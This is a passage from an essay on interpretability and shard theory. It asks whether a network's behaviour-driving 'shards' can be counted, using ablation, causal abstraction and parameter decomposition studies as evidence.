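
Whether effects add up also depends on the units. In the last column, the baby reaches with probability 0.98 with both circuits, 0.95 with A alone and 0.73 with B alone. Removing A lowers this probability by 0.25 and removing B lowers it by 0.03, but removing both lowers it by 0.48, more than the two separate effects combined. So the circuits interact when we measure probabilities, even though they are independent when we measure logits. Logits are the natural choice if the network adds the contributions together at its last layer, as in Lang's picture.

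Someone who has tested all four combinations knows exactly what A and B do, but can still count a redundant pair as two shards or as one shard with a spare part.

Redundancy is also a practical problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and notes that an ablation can leave behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensate. It recommends more targeted interventions.

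Yavuz looked for alternatives of this kind in three language models, using two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases. Copying those of 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference.

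This doesn't necessarily mean that the models had backup circuits. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can take 1 off the margin in favour of the correct answer. If the margin is 4.5, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and many pairs of such groups share no neurons. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, although groups usually did somewhat less than the sum of their members. Separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the margin was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. The number of sufficient groups may therefore depend more on how easily a decision can be changed than on how many mechanisms produce it.

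### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction extends these tests from single parts to a whole hypothesis. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and tests whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. One algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two answers.

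The researcher also needs a mapping from each step of the algorithm to activity in the network. If a group of neurons records whether the left pair matches, then replacing its activations on an input whose left pair doesn't match with those from an input whose left pair does should reverse the network's answer. The researcher repeats this with many inputs and calculates how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. This score is called interchange intervention accuracy.

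For shards, the algorithm could have one variable for the activation of the juice-shard and another for the activation of the shard for interacting with adults, each adding to the logits. A high score would be good evidence for this division if rival divisions scored badly.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

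They started from the network and looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They found 85, and could interpret the neurons in each as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates, and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates under every swap. They found such neurons for both algorithms, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

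Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the counts, at least up to four functions, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

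These numbers are too high as a measure of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but both would be true if the network contained two copies. They also count two circuits as separate when the only difference is one dispensable connection. And a circuit can produce the behaviour in isolation without the intact network relying on it.

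Some of the disagreement is harder to dismiss. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed every swap. Individual neurons were also ambiguous, because if a neuron has three typical activation levels, an analyst can often count the middle one as either 0 or 1, much as one can group Shagrir's medium voltage with low or high. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't resolve this, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

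Bayat Makou and colleagues give a more reassuring account of why circuits differ. They extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that when several connections can do the same job, the search keeps only some of them, and small differences in the input can determine which. Different circuits can then each capture part of one mechanism. Their tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two separate rules.

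The reassurance may not hold when the method changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the premise of Méloux and colleagues and varies seven choices an analyst has to make. The resulting circuits weren't functionally interchangeable. So two analysts who agreed on the network and the behaviour could still report parts that do different things.

More generally, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Twenty components have more than a million subsets, so many subsets will add up to nearly the same output. If the network's decision wins by a comfortable margin, the small differences between these outputs won't change it. A circuit's ability to reproduce a baby's reaching is therefore weak evidence that it is the baby's juice-shard.

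### When any mapping will do

Méloux and colleagues mapped each gate to particular neurons. Many researchers allow more flexible mappings, because networks often spread a piece of information across many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if there is no limit on this flexibility. They proved that a network will match any algorithm for its task perfectly, under some mapping, if it meets five conditions:

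- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the second condition lets a complicated mapping recover the input from a layer's activity and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. The third lets the mapping turn the swapped values back into activity that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The network passes the test because the mapping itself has carried out the algorithm's computation.

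Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such mappings in practice. For the task with two pairs of objects, linear mappings worked well in the early layers of a small network but much less well in the third. This drop seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate answers. With non-linear mappings, nearly every swap succeeded in every layer. Non-linear mappings also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

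Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm selects a name by checking the order of the names. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models, and also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the right mapping. One algorithm for the pairs task, which begins by copying the first object, scored only about 50% with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear mappings.

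Removing parts of the network could distinguish the cheese agent's three divisions. But if the experimenter may define the parts by any mapping, each division could probably pass its own test, and looking inside the network might no longer help to tell them apart.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades earlier, arguing that physical systems implement so many computations that it is uninformative to say a system implements one. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel reconstructs the argument from the assumption that a system implements a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that they follow one another in the right order. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label them "green", "amber", "red" and "green" again, then on this assumption the rock is running a traffic-light program. By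 the same method, a laptop implements every sorting algorithm at once, so we can't explain why it sorts slowly by saying that it uses a slow algorithm.

The usual reply is to require more than a matching sequence of states. David Chalmers, for example, requires the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the computation. The labels on the rock's states fail this test because they don't specify what would have happened if one part of the rock had been in a different state. But causal abstraction already includes a requirement of this kind, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem holds anyway. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the original.

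### Which mappings should count?

Geiger and his co-authors accept that a network can implement an algorithm under even a very strange mapping, but they think such a mapping may explain nothing. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child is comparing two judgements of sameness, replacing the faces with arrows should make little difference.

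The results with names support this approach, since Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mapping failed on sentences with names that were not used to fit it. A mapping for a juice-shard should likewise work for new pouches and rooms. This restriction is principled because the success of a prediction depends on the network's behaviour rather than the analyst's preference. The analyst must still decide which new situations matter, and more than one mapping might predict them all.

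Restricting mappings to linear ones has some basis in how networks work. A layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a single direction. But the restriction also assumes that the particular network being studied stores the relevant information linearly. Geiger and his co-authors cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, and a linear mapping could miss a shard that depended on information stored like this.

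Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also be too permissive. They looked for a mechanism that no competent language model should have, one that makes a verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman", and they found it with a linear mapping. The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that affects whether the next verb is singular or plural. The mapping joined the two, so swapping the subject's gender changed the verb, although the model doesn't normally connect these directions.

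A shard could be spurious in the same way. An analyst might join a direction that registers juice to one that triggers reaching, and conclude that the network has a juice-shard when it reaches for some other reason. Mini and colleagues avoided this risk by replacing whole channels instead of fitting a mapping, but this limited them to the units the network's designers had provided.

Ablation can help check whether a network uses a candidate shard. The same study used a linear mapping to find a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to control carrying the one in two-digit addition. Removing the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so they contributed little to its performance. Requiring a shard to contribute to decisions in normal operation is reasonable and would exclude many spurious parts. But this requirement can't be applied mechanically, because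 removing a real shard may also change very little if another circuit can take over.

Other restrictions are mostly conventions. An analyst has to decide how accurate a match must be, how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy, and how many variables the algorithm should have. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity once they allowed non-linear mappings. An analyst who prefers fewer variables will tend to report fewer shards.

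Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, argues that we can identify a gate like Shagrir's by what it does to voltages, without deciding whether it computes "and" or "or". On this approach, we would identify a shard by its effects on other parts of the network, without asking whether it is "about" juice.

That would settle some disputes over names, but no two systems share a complete physical description. Dewhurst admits it is unclear how to separate the physical details that matter from those that don't in a non-arbitrary way, and suggests that relying on expert judgement may be the best available answer.

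Curtis-Trudel instead accepts that many descriptions apply at once, using an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards has no number until we say what we are counting, since it may be 52 cards or one pack. Once we have chosen, the answer is a matter of fact, and there can be good reasons for choosing one way of counting over another. Experiments could likewise support different counts for the maze-solving network, but the question of how many shards it has is incomplete until we say how to count them.

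## Do a network's weights divide into one preferred set of parts?

Facts about a network might still favour some units over others, regardless of who counts them. Parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations, is the research that comes closest to testing this.

A network's weights form one long list of numbers. A decomposition is a set of lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to the original. This definition alone rules out very little, because anyone can add any list of that length to one component and subtract it from another without changing the total. Whether only one division remains depends on the further requirements researchers impose.

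### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the approach. The components should add up to the network's weights and be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. These criteria are based on the minimum description length principle, which says that the shortest description of some data is the best. Describing a network neuron by neuron is accurate but long, and a single neuron often takes part in unrelated computations.

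Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues argue that a single direction in the space of all weights holds the fact. Changing the weights along that direction should alter the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.

Attribution-based decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for a given input. It keeps the few that contribute most and trains them to reproduce the output by themselves. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but each component took up as much memory as the whole network. The results were also correct only if the researchers chose almost exactly the right number of components to keep.

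*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) dealt with both problems. The method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents that are rank-one matrices, the simplest possible kind. Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activity points in one direction and writes that amount in another direction. A second network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance for each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the original network's output. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be scaled down by any amount or removed. Another penalty keeps the importances low.

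This worked on all the earlier toy models and on two harder ones. The researchers still had to group subcomponents into full components, but they knew the right groups because they had designed the models.

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey measured how far a network's output was from a reference output for each input, and calculated the gradient of this difference with respect to the weights. They then looked for a set of directions in weight space, a few of which could reconstruct any given gradient. The method recovered the intended subnetworks of four toy models almost perfectly. It is similar to Drori's plan for finding shards in weight updates, except that the gradients come from the trained network and contain no record of past rewards. As Christensen and Smith point out, it reconstructs gradients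 rather than weights, so its directions needn't sum to the network's weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole language model. Their method has four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- As few components as possible matter for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
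- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. They strengthened the third requirement most. Random removals rarely include the most damaging combinations, so their method also searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the components to withstand them. They call this adversarial decomposition. When they left the search out of training, they could later find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal made the output worse than random.

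### Why a lookup table fails

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to explain why the third requirement has to be so strict. For each training input, they invent a component that gives the network's output for that input by itself. They then add one final component to make the total equal the network's weights. The components add up correctly, and only one matters for each input. But they are a lookup table, which anyone could build without examining the network's internals, and they wouldn't help predict its response to a new input.

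A network with one weight is enough to show how the third requirement excludes this. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2, and the only inputs in the data are 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has a component of 2 for each input and a final component of −4, since

2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2

For the input 1, only the first component is supposed to matter, and by itself it gives the right output, 2. But the experimenter may leave any of the others on. If the second stays on, the weight and the output are both 4. If the final component stays on instead, the output is −2. The lookup table therefore fails the test, while a division with a single component of 2 passes.

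The same requirement penalizes transferring influence between parts. Suppose a division gains a component g and another, −g, that cancels it. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output on any input where g has an effect. Both therefore count as important for those inputs, and the division uses more components than it needs.

### Two versions of the cheese agent

The cheese agent shows how these requirements could choose between divisions that fit the same behaviour. Its logit advantage for the cheese was +2, 0 or −2, depending on whether the cheese was near, at a middling distance or far. Suppose the network contains one signal, N, that is 1 when the cheese is near, another, F, that is 1 when it is far, and a third that is always 1. It computes

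d = 2N − 2F

so its weights on the three signals are (2, −2, 0). The table shows each of the earlier divisions as a set of components, and how many components are important at each distance.

| Division | Components | Near | Middling | Far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheese and corner | (2, −2, 2) and (0, 0, −2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B: nearer target | (2, −2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C: two habits | (2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

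A does worst, partly because its two components cancel out at the middling distance and so both count as important there. B and C tie. To settle cases like this, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty under which one component costs more than two components that are each important half as often. If a component is important for s inputs, its penalty is proportional to

s log₂(1 + s)

That gives about 3.2 for B and 2 for C, so C wins.

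Suppose instead that the network represents distance as a single number D, which is 1, 0 or −1, and computes d = 2D. The agent behaves exactly as before, but C is no longer available. Any component that responds to D when the cheese is near also responds when it is far, so no division can separate the two habits. B is now the best of the three divisions.

Two agents with identical policies can therefore receive different divisions because of a real difference between their networks. We should expect this if each network has a privileged division. The weak point is the choice between B and C in the first network, which depends entirely on the extra penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this penalty is the best one, and they say nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a component is.

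### The same number at every size

The language model they decomposed is small, with four layers and 67 million weights. They divided 24 matrices, containing about 28 million of those weights, and allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were "live", meaning their average importance was above a tiny threshold. On average, 205 of them were important for any one token (a word or part of a word).

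Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. One is active on the word "it", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most of the attention subcomponents were spread over several attention heads, the units that designers build into language models to bring in information from earlier tokens. One such subcomponent helped several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing it greatly reduced that attention.

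The best evidence for a preferred division comes from changing the number of subcomponents available. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, and the number of live ones stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The decomposition's accuracy and the number of subcomponents it used per token barely changed. By comparison, transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does, used nearly all the items available, so the number they used grew with the size of the dictionary.

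This stable count is lower than 9,972 because it uses a different threshold for counting a subcomponent as live. The model therefore has no single number of subcomponents, but the count doesn't simply reflect how many the researchers provided, whereas for transcoders it largely does.

A second test is less convincing. When a transcoder with about 4,000 items was compared with one with about 32,000, 57% of the smaller one's items had more than one match in the larger, which suggests that broad items had split. When the smallest decomposition into subcomponents was compared with the largest, 2.7% of the smaller one's subcomponents had more than one match. But subcomponents from different runs often don't resemble each other closely, so many may have had no match at all.

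The decomposition is also an imperfect copy of the model. With only the important subcomponents switched on, it predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. With all of them on, it does about as well as the original did after 82%, so the subcomponents labelled unimportant evidently contribute something.

### Different seeds, different subcomponents

A stable number of parts would be more significant if each run also found the same parts. In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues compare decompositions of the same model that began from different random seeds. They match each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run and average the cosine similarities.

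| What they compared | Average similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that subcomponents write to | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Directions that subcomponents read from | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 | not given |
| Transcoders for single layers | 0.81 | not given |
| Transcoders that span layers | 0.61 | not given |

The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. The figure for whole subcomponents looks especially low because it combines two sources of disagreement. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is about 0.25. Comparing the individual directions with the transcoders is fairer, but the transcoders still agree better. The training objective may explain some of this difference. Transcoders normally learn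 to reproduce each layer's activations, whereas subcomponents have to preserve the model's final output. Training transcoders on the final output too lowered their similarity to 0.44 and 0.35.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) lists several reasons why runs might disagree, some of them harmless. Suppose part of a network copies two numbers, x and y, unchanged. One run could use one subcomponent for x and another for y, while a second run could use one for x + y and another for x − y. In each case, the two subcomponents add up to the same matrix, and only that sum is a fact about the network.

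Two parts of the network that communicate may also drift together during decomposition, so that one writes in a slightly altered direction and the other reads from it. Some runs may stop before finding the best solution.

Grouping subcomponents raises the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. It should restore most of the agreement if mechanisms like the copying of x and y are the main cause of the disagreement. The grouping may be putting the wrong subcomponents together, or the disagreement may mostly have other causes.

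Bushnaq and colleagues take seriously the possibility that no single correct set exists. Networks may learn so easily because many different settings of their weights work well, and there could similarly be a space of equally good components that are all faithful to the network. They also note that claiming good components are the network's true mechanisms requires first accepting "philosophically" that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

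### Seventy-seven parts or 1,708

Decompositions agree more closely on narrow tasks. Vigouroux and Sharkey modified the method to decompose only what a network uses on chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. They applied it to the same four-layer model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds gave very similar subcomponents, especially in the directions they read from. One run found 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them had a strong match among the subcomponents found by decomposing the model on each prompt separately.

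They then tested whether they could use such parts to predict the effects of an edit. In a larger, 12-layer model, they chose two pairs of subcomponents and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions for other text hardly changed. The method doesn't train subcomponents to permit swaps like this, so the result is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something the model uses.

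However, the full decomposition of the four-layer model uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same two code prompts, compared with 77 in the narrow one. The counts differ because the two decompositions were fitted to different sets of inputs. One reason the narrow count is lower is that subcomponents that always act together on the chosen inputs can be merged. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore recommend choosing inputs that separate the parts at the granularity one wants.

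### How much removal should a division survive?

The third requirement is that removing unimportant parts in any combination should leave the output unchanged. In practice, whether this holds depends on how hard one searches for a damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the model's predictions before and after removing parts, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

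| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

When a brief search chooses which supposedly unimportant parts to remove, the damage is limited. A longer search finds combinations whose removal drastically changes the model's predictions, so the decomposition fails the strict requirement.

Bushnaq and colleagues think perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because a network may contain many circuits that each add a little noise when they aren't in use. Suppose 500 such circuits each raise a logit by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01, so that their effects cancel out. A search that removes only the 500 that lower the logit raises it by 5, but it would be odd to say the network had been relying on all 1,000. To discourage such finely tuned removals when they evaluate a decomposition, the researchers make the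 search use the same removals across a batch of inputs.

They don't fully answer how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals people will realistically want to make, and on which inputs. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to edit a model. But it makes the line between important and unimportant parts depend partly on the observer's purpose, and a privileged division shouldn't depend on that.

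Redundancy causes a different problem. If either of two circuits is enough to make a baby reach for juice, a decomposition that uses as few parts as possible needs to count only one of them as important, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers, either of which could copy a number, and found that the targeted method missed many of the subcomponents involved. They saw preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed a language model on web-page styling code. A developer who used such a decomposition to remove an unwanted shard could leave in place a backup that does the same job.

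### From subcomponents to shards

Subcomponents are probably too small to be shards. Christensen and Smith decomposed a toy network that finds a marked token and then copies whatever follows it. They found 16 subcomponents, 11 of them in a single matrix. They think the network needs that many there because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. Counting these 11 as separate influences would be strange, so we need some way to group subcomponents.

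Bushnaq and colleagues group them by looking for the shortest description of what the model uses on each input. They minimise

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents it contains. The first term is the cost of saying which group is active, and the second is the cost of describing what is in it. If two subcomponents often act together, merging them saves having to name both. The disadvantage is that one then has to describe both even when only one matters. The setting α determines how heavily this counts.

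For two subcomponents that are important equally often, merging is worthwhile if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where c is the proportion of times when one is important that the other is too. With 10,000 groups, the consequences are as follows.

| α | How often two subcomponents must coincide to be merged |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 13% of the time |
| 10 | more than 60% of the time |
| 100 | more than 94% of the time |

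Two subcomponents that coincide half the time are therefore one component when α is 1 and two when it is 10. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune α carefully, because they could usually interpret individual subcomponents without grouping them.

Their procedure also considers only subcomponents that are important at the same position in a text. A baby uses one subshard to cry until someone brings the juice, then another to grab it. A method that grouped subshards only by simultaneous activity could easily separate these two, although both help the baby get juice.

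Individual subcomponents agree slightly less between seeds than groups do. This comparison doesn't support the view that a network's small parts are better determined than the way they group into shards, even though the number of live subcomponents is fairly stable and the number of groups depends on α. When a mechanism copies two numbers, the group is fixed but its subcomponents are arbitrary. A juice-shard could therefore be the same in every decomposition even if no two decompositions divided it into the same subshards.

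### Can activations settle the choice?

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the network's activations can narrow the choice. In their method, each component switches on and off together with one feature in the activations, so the component and its feature have to make sense together.

Cao and colleagues compared their method with adversarial decomposition on single matrices from three language models. Another language model was given four examples that activated a component and one that didn't, and had to pick the one that didn't. It was right 57% to 68% of the time for Cao and colleagues' components, against 20% for guessing. For components from adversarial decomposition, it was right 37% of the time on GPT-2, but only 20% and 22% on two larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues had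 found their subcomponents about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoders, provided they ignored importances below 0.1. When Cao and colleagues also ignored importances below 0.1, the results on the larger models remained close to chance.

These results raise doubts about whether adversarial decomposition will work on larger models, although it was designed for whole networks rather than single matrices. The results don't show that Cao and colleagues have found the privileged division. Their method drops the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, so it is less able to rule out divisions like the lookup table. It also uses a type of sparse autoencoder to decide which components are active, so it may share the instability of those autoencoders' dictionaries. Being easy to interpret isn't enough either, since the dictionaries for a randomly weighted GPT-2 were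 also easy to interpret.

All the methods that split weights into a sum assume that a network's mechanisms combine by addition. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Olah and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2025. If the assumption is false, the components could add up exactly to the original weights and still not correspond to separate mechanisms.

### What a test on the mouse would need

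Nobody appears to have published a parameter decomposition of a policy network trained by reinforcement learning, so there is no direct evidence about shards in the sense Pope and Turner intended. The maze-solving network would be a practical place to start. It has about an eighth as many weights as Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and they say the approach can readily be applied to any architecture.

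The choice of mazes would probably affect the result. In the training mazes, the cheese is in the corner, so any subcomponents for cheese and for the corner would tend to be important in the same mazes. A decomposition that used only those mazes might merge them. Adding mazes with the cheese elsewhere would improve the chance of separating them, even though the network would be the same.

Such a decomposition could also help researchers use reinforcement history, which was more useful for grouping computations than for identifying them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update in terms of a network's existing subcomponents, to see which ones it strengthens, weakens or alters. Drori hoped to find shards in the updates themselves, whereas researchers using this approach would first identify the parts by removing them and then check which ones the rewards for cheese had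 strengthened. They would need to repeat the analysis with several seeds, because two decompositions of the same network might describe the same update differently.

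## What if shards share circuitry or contain one another?

Decomposing the mouse's network would probably reveal parts that, like channel 121, help it reach both the cheese and the corner. It might also reveal small parts inside larger ones. Neither finding would rule out shards, but both would affect what it means to count them.

A baby's drives towards juice and towards friendly adults could be related in at least four ways.

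| Structure | Sketch | Does counting make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shards | scene → juice circuit → action; scene → adult circuit → action | Yes, there are two |
| Shards sharing a part | scene → world model → juice circuit and adult circuit → planner → action | Yes, but their boundaries are unclear |
| Nested shards | (grab + cry) = juice; (juice + adults) = comfort | Only at a chosen level |
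| One tightly coupled circuit | scene → everything → action | Hardly, since there is nothing to tell apart |

When shards share circuitry, it can be clear how many there are even if their boundaries are not. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights. Only juice-seeking uses 300 of them, only adult-seeking uses 200, and both use the remaining 500, which hold a world model and a planner. There are two shards however we treat the shared weights. But the juice-shard has 300 weights if we exclude the shared ones and 800 if we include them. If each shard includes everything it uses, their sizes add up to 1,500 weights, because the shared ones are counted twice.

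When shards are nested, their number depends on the level at which we count. Suppose a drive for comfort contains two shards, each with three subshards. We could count one drive, two shards or six subshards. We could also count four parts by splitting either shard and leaving the other whole, which makes five possible divisions in all. Without the hierarchy, there would be 203 ways to group the six subshards. A real hierarchy would therefore rule out nearly every division, but it wouldn't determine which of the remaining five to use.

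Removing parts of the network can help distinguish these structures. Neuroscientists call it a double dissociation when removing one part weakens only juice-seeking and removing another weakens only adult-seeking. Separate shards should show this pattern. Shards that share a planner should also show it when the parts removed are ones they don't share, but removing the planner would damage both drives. If both drives come from one tightly coupled circuit, removing any part that weakens one would probably weaken the other.

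### One big circuit

Millidge had wondered why behaviour should split into shards at all. In 2022 he concluded that shard theory makes an empirical claim, that training tends to build loosely coupled subnetworks, each of which carries out some behaviour that reward has strengthened. The main rival is what he called the "one-big-circuit" view, in which everything in the network is tightly coupled and each reward event modifies all of it, slightly changing the probability of every action.

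Part of this description fits separate shards too. With softmax, strengthening even an isolated juice circuit would lower the probability of every other action whenever that circuit was active. To tell the views apart, we would have to look at situations where the juice circuit is inactive. If rewards for juice also change how the baby responds to adults when no juice is around, the two drives probably share weights.

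Millidge also described a network that divides up its perception instead of its behaviour. Several "perceptual shards" would each interpret the scene, and a single procedure would then choose the action. The mouse's eleven cheese-tracking channels could be perceptual shards.

He thought the evidence at the time was mixed. In the image classifier InceptionV1, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and each later feature depends on many earlier ones. Language models seemed to contain more independent circuits, such as one that continues repeated sequences. He knew of almost no research on the internals of reasonably large policy networks.

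The early description of shards as hills explains why specialisation matters here. A three-layer network would learn in exactly the same way whether we called it one agent or three agents that pass messages to each other. But suppose rewards for solving maths problems changed only one layer, and rewards for helping people changed only another. Those two layers would come to pursue different things, and the boundary between them would mark a real difference.

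### Shared or separate world models

Pope and Turner wrote that shards are not full subagents, to avoid suggesting that a mind is full of little people. When a reader asked what this meant, the answer was a guess that even the most advanced shards would lack private world models that they could consult in relative isolation from the others. If so, shards would have a world model as a shared part.

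A commenter on the original post suggested that shards might have separate world models after all, based on a hypothesis by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy. They propose that people choose between options by recalling what each was like, and that the relevant memories sit in physically separate networks, which have to take turns reaching the neurons that make the decision. Each memory network that favours or opposes an action would then be a shard, or at least an important part of one. For example, a baby's memory that juice tasted sweet is a tiny world model that predicts what happens if the baby drinks juice but contains nothing about when to say "thank you".

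This proposal would give shards physical boundaries, but there would be a great many shards. What Pope and Turner call the juice-shard would be a collection of memories. The proposal is also about brains, whereas a standard artificial network runs the same weights on every input, so it doesn't have separate memory stores that stay inactive until needed.

An experimenter could test whether two drives share a world model. Suppose the baby, while looking for juice, discovers that the kitchen door is locked, and its favourite toy is in the kitchen too. If the drives share a world model, the baby should stop heading for the kitchen when it wants the toy. If each drive has its own, the toy-shard might keep sending the baby to the locked door.

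### From heuristics to subagents

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked with Lee and Kondor on the theorem about subagents, objected to the claim that shards are "just" collections of subshards. He thought the most useful version of the theory would describe a hierarchy in which simple heuristics combine into subagents, and those combine into larger subagents, with each level more goal-directed than the one below. For instance, a person's various habits of caring about others might merge into a subagent that consistently pursues everyone's welfare. Ngo complained that shard theorists were so determined to refute the idea that a mind is a single rational maximiser that they ignored how rational agents could emerge from shards.

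Turner replied that he wasn't ignoring the question and had written about it in some detail. He also denied that shard theory merely restates the common assumption that networks are sets of heuristics. He took that assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about heuristics that interlock to produce intelligence. But when another critic complained that the theory describes simple rules and negotiating agents with little in between, Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap.

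If Ngo is right about the hierarchy, it is unclear which level's parts should count as the shards. Pope and Turner put shards one step above subshards such as the grabbing rule. Ngo is more interested in the higher levels, where parts start to resemble agents. An experimenter might be able to remove a part at each level and correctly predict the result, in which case several divisions would be privileged. One level would stand out if its parts were strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other, and if this contrast was much smaller at the levels above and below.

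### How modular are trained networks?

Researchers had looked for parts like these well before shard theory. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next, on many cognitive tasks. They found groups of neurons that each contributed to only some of them. Dobs and colleagues reported in 2022 that image networks trained to recognise both faces and objects had split into a subnetwork for each.

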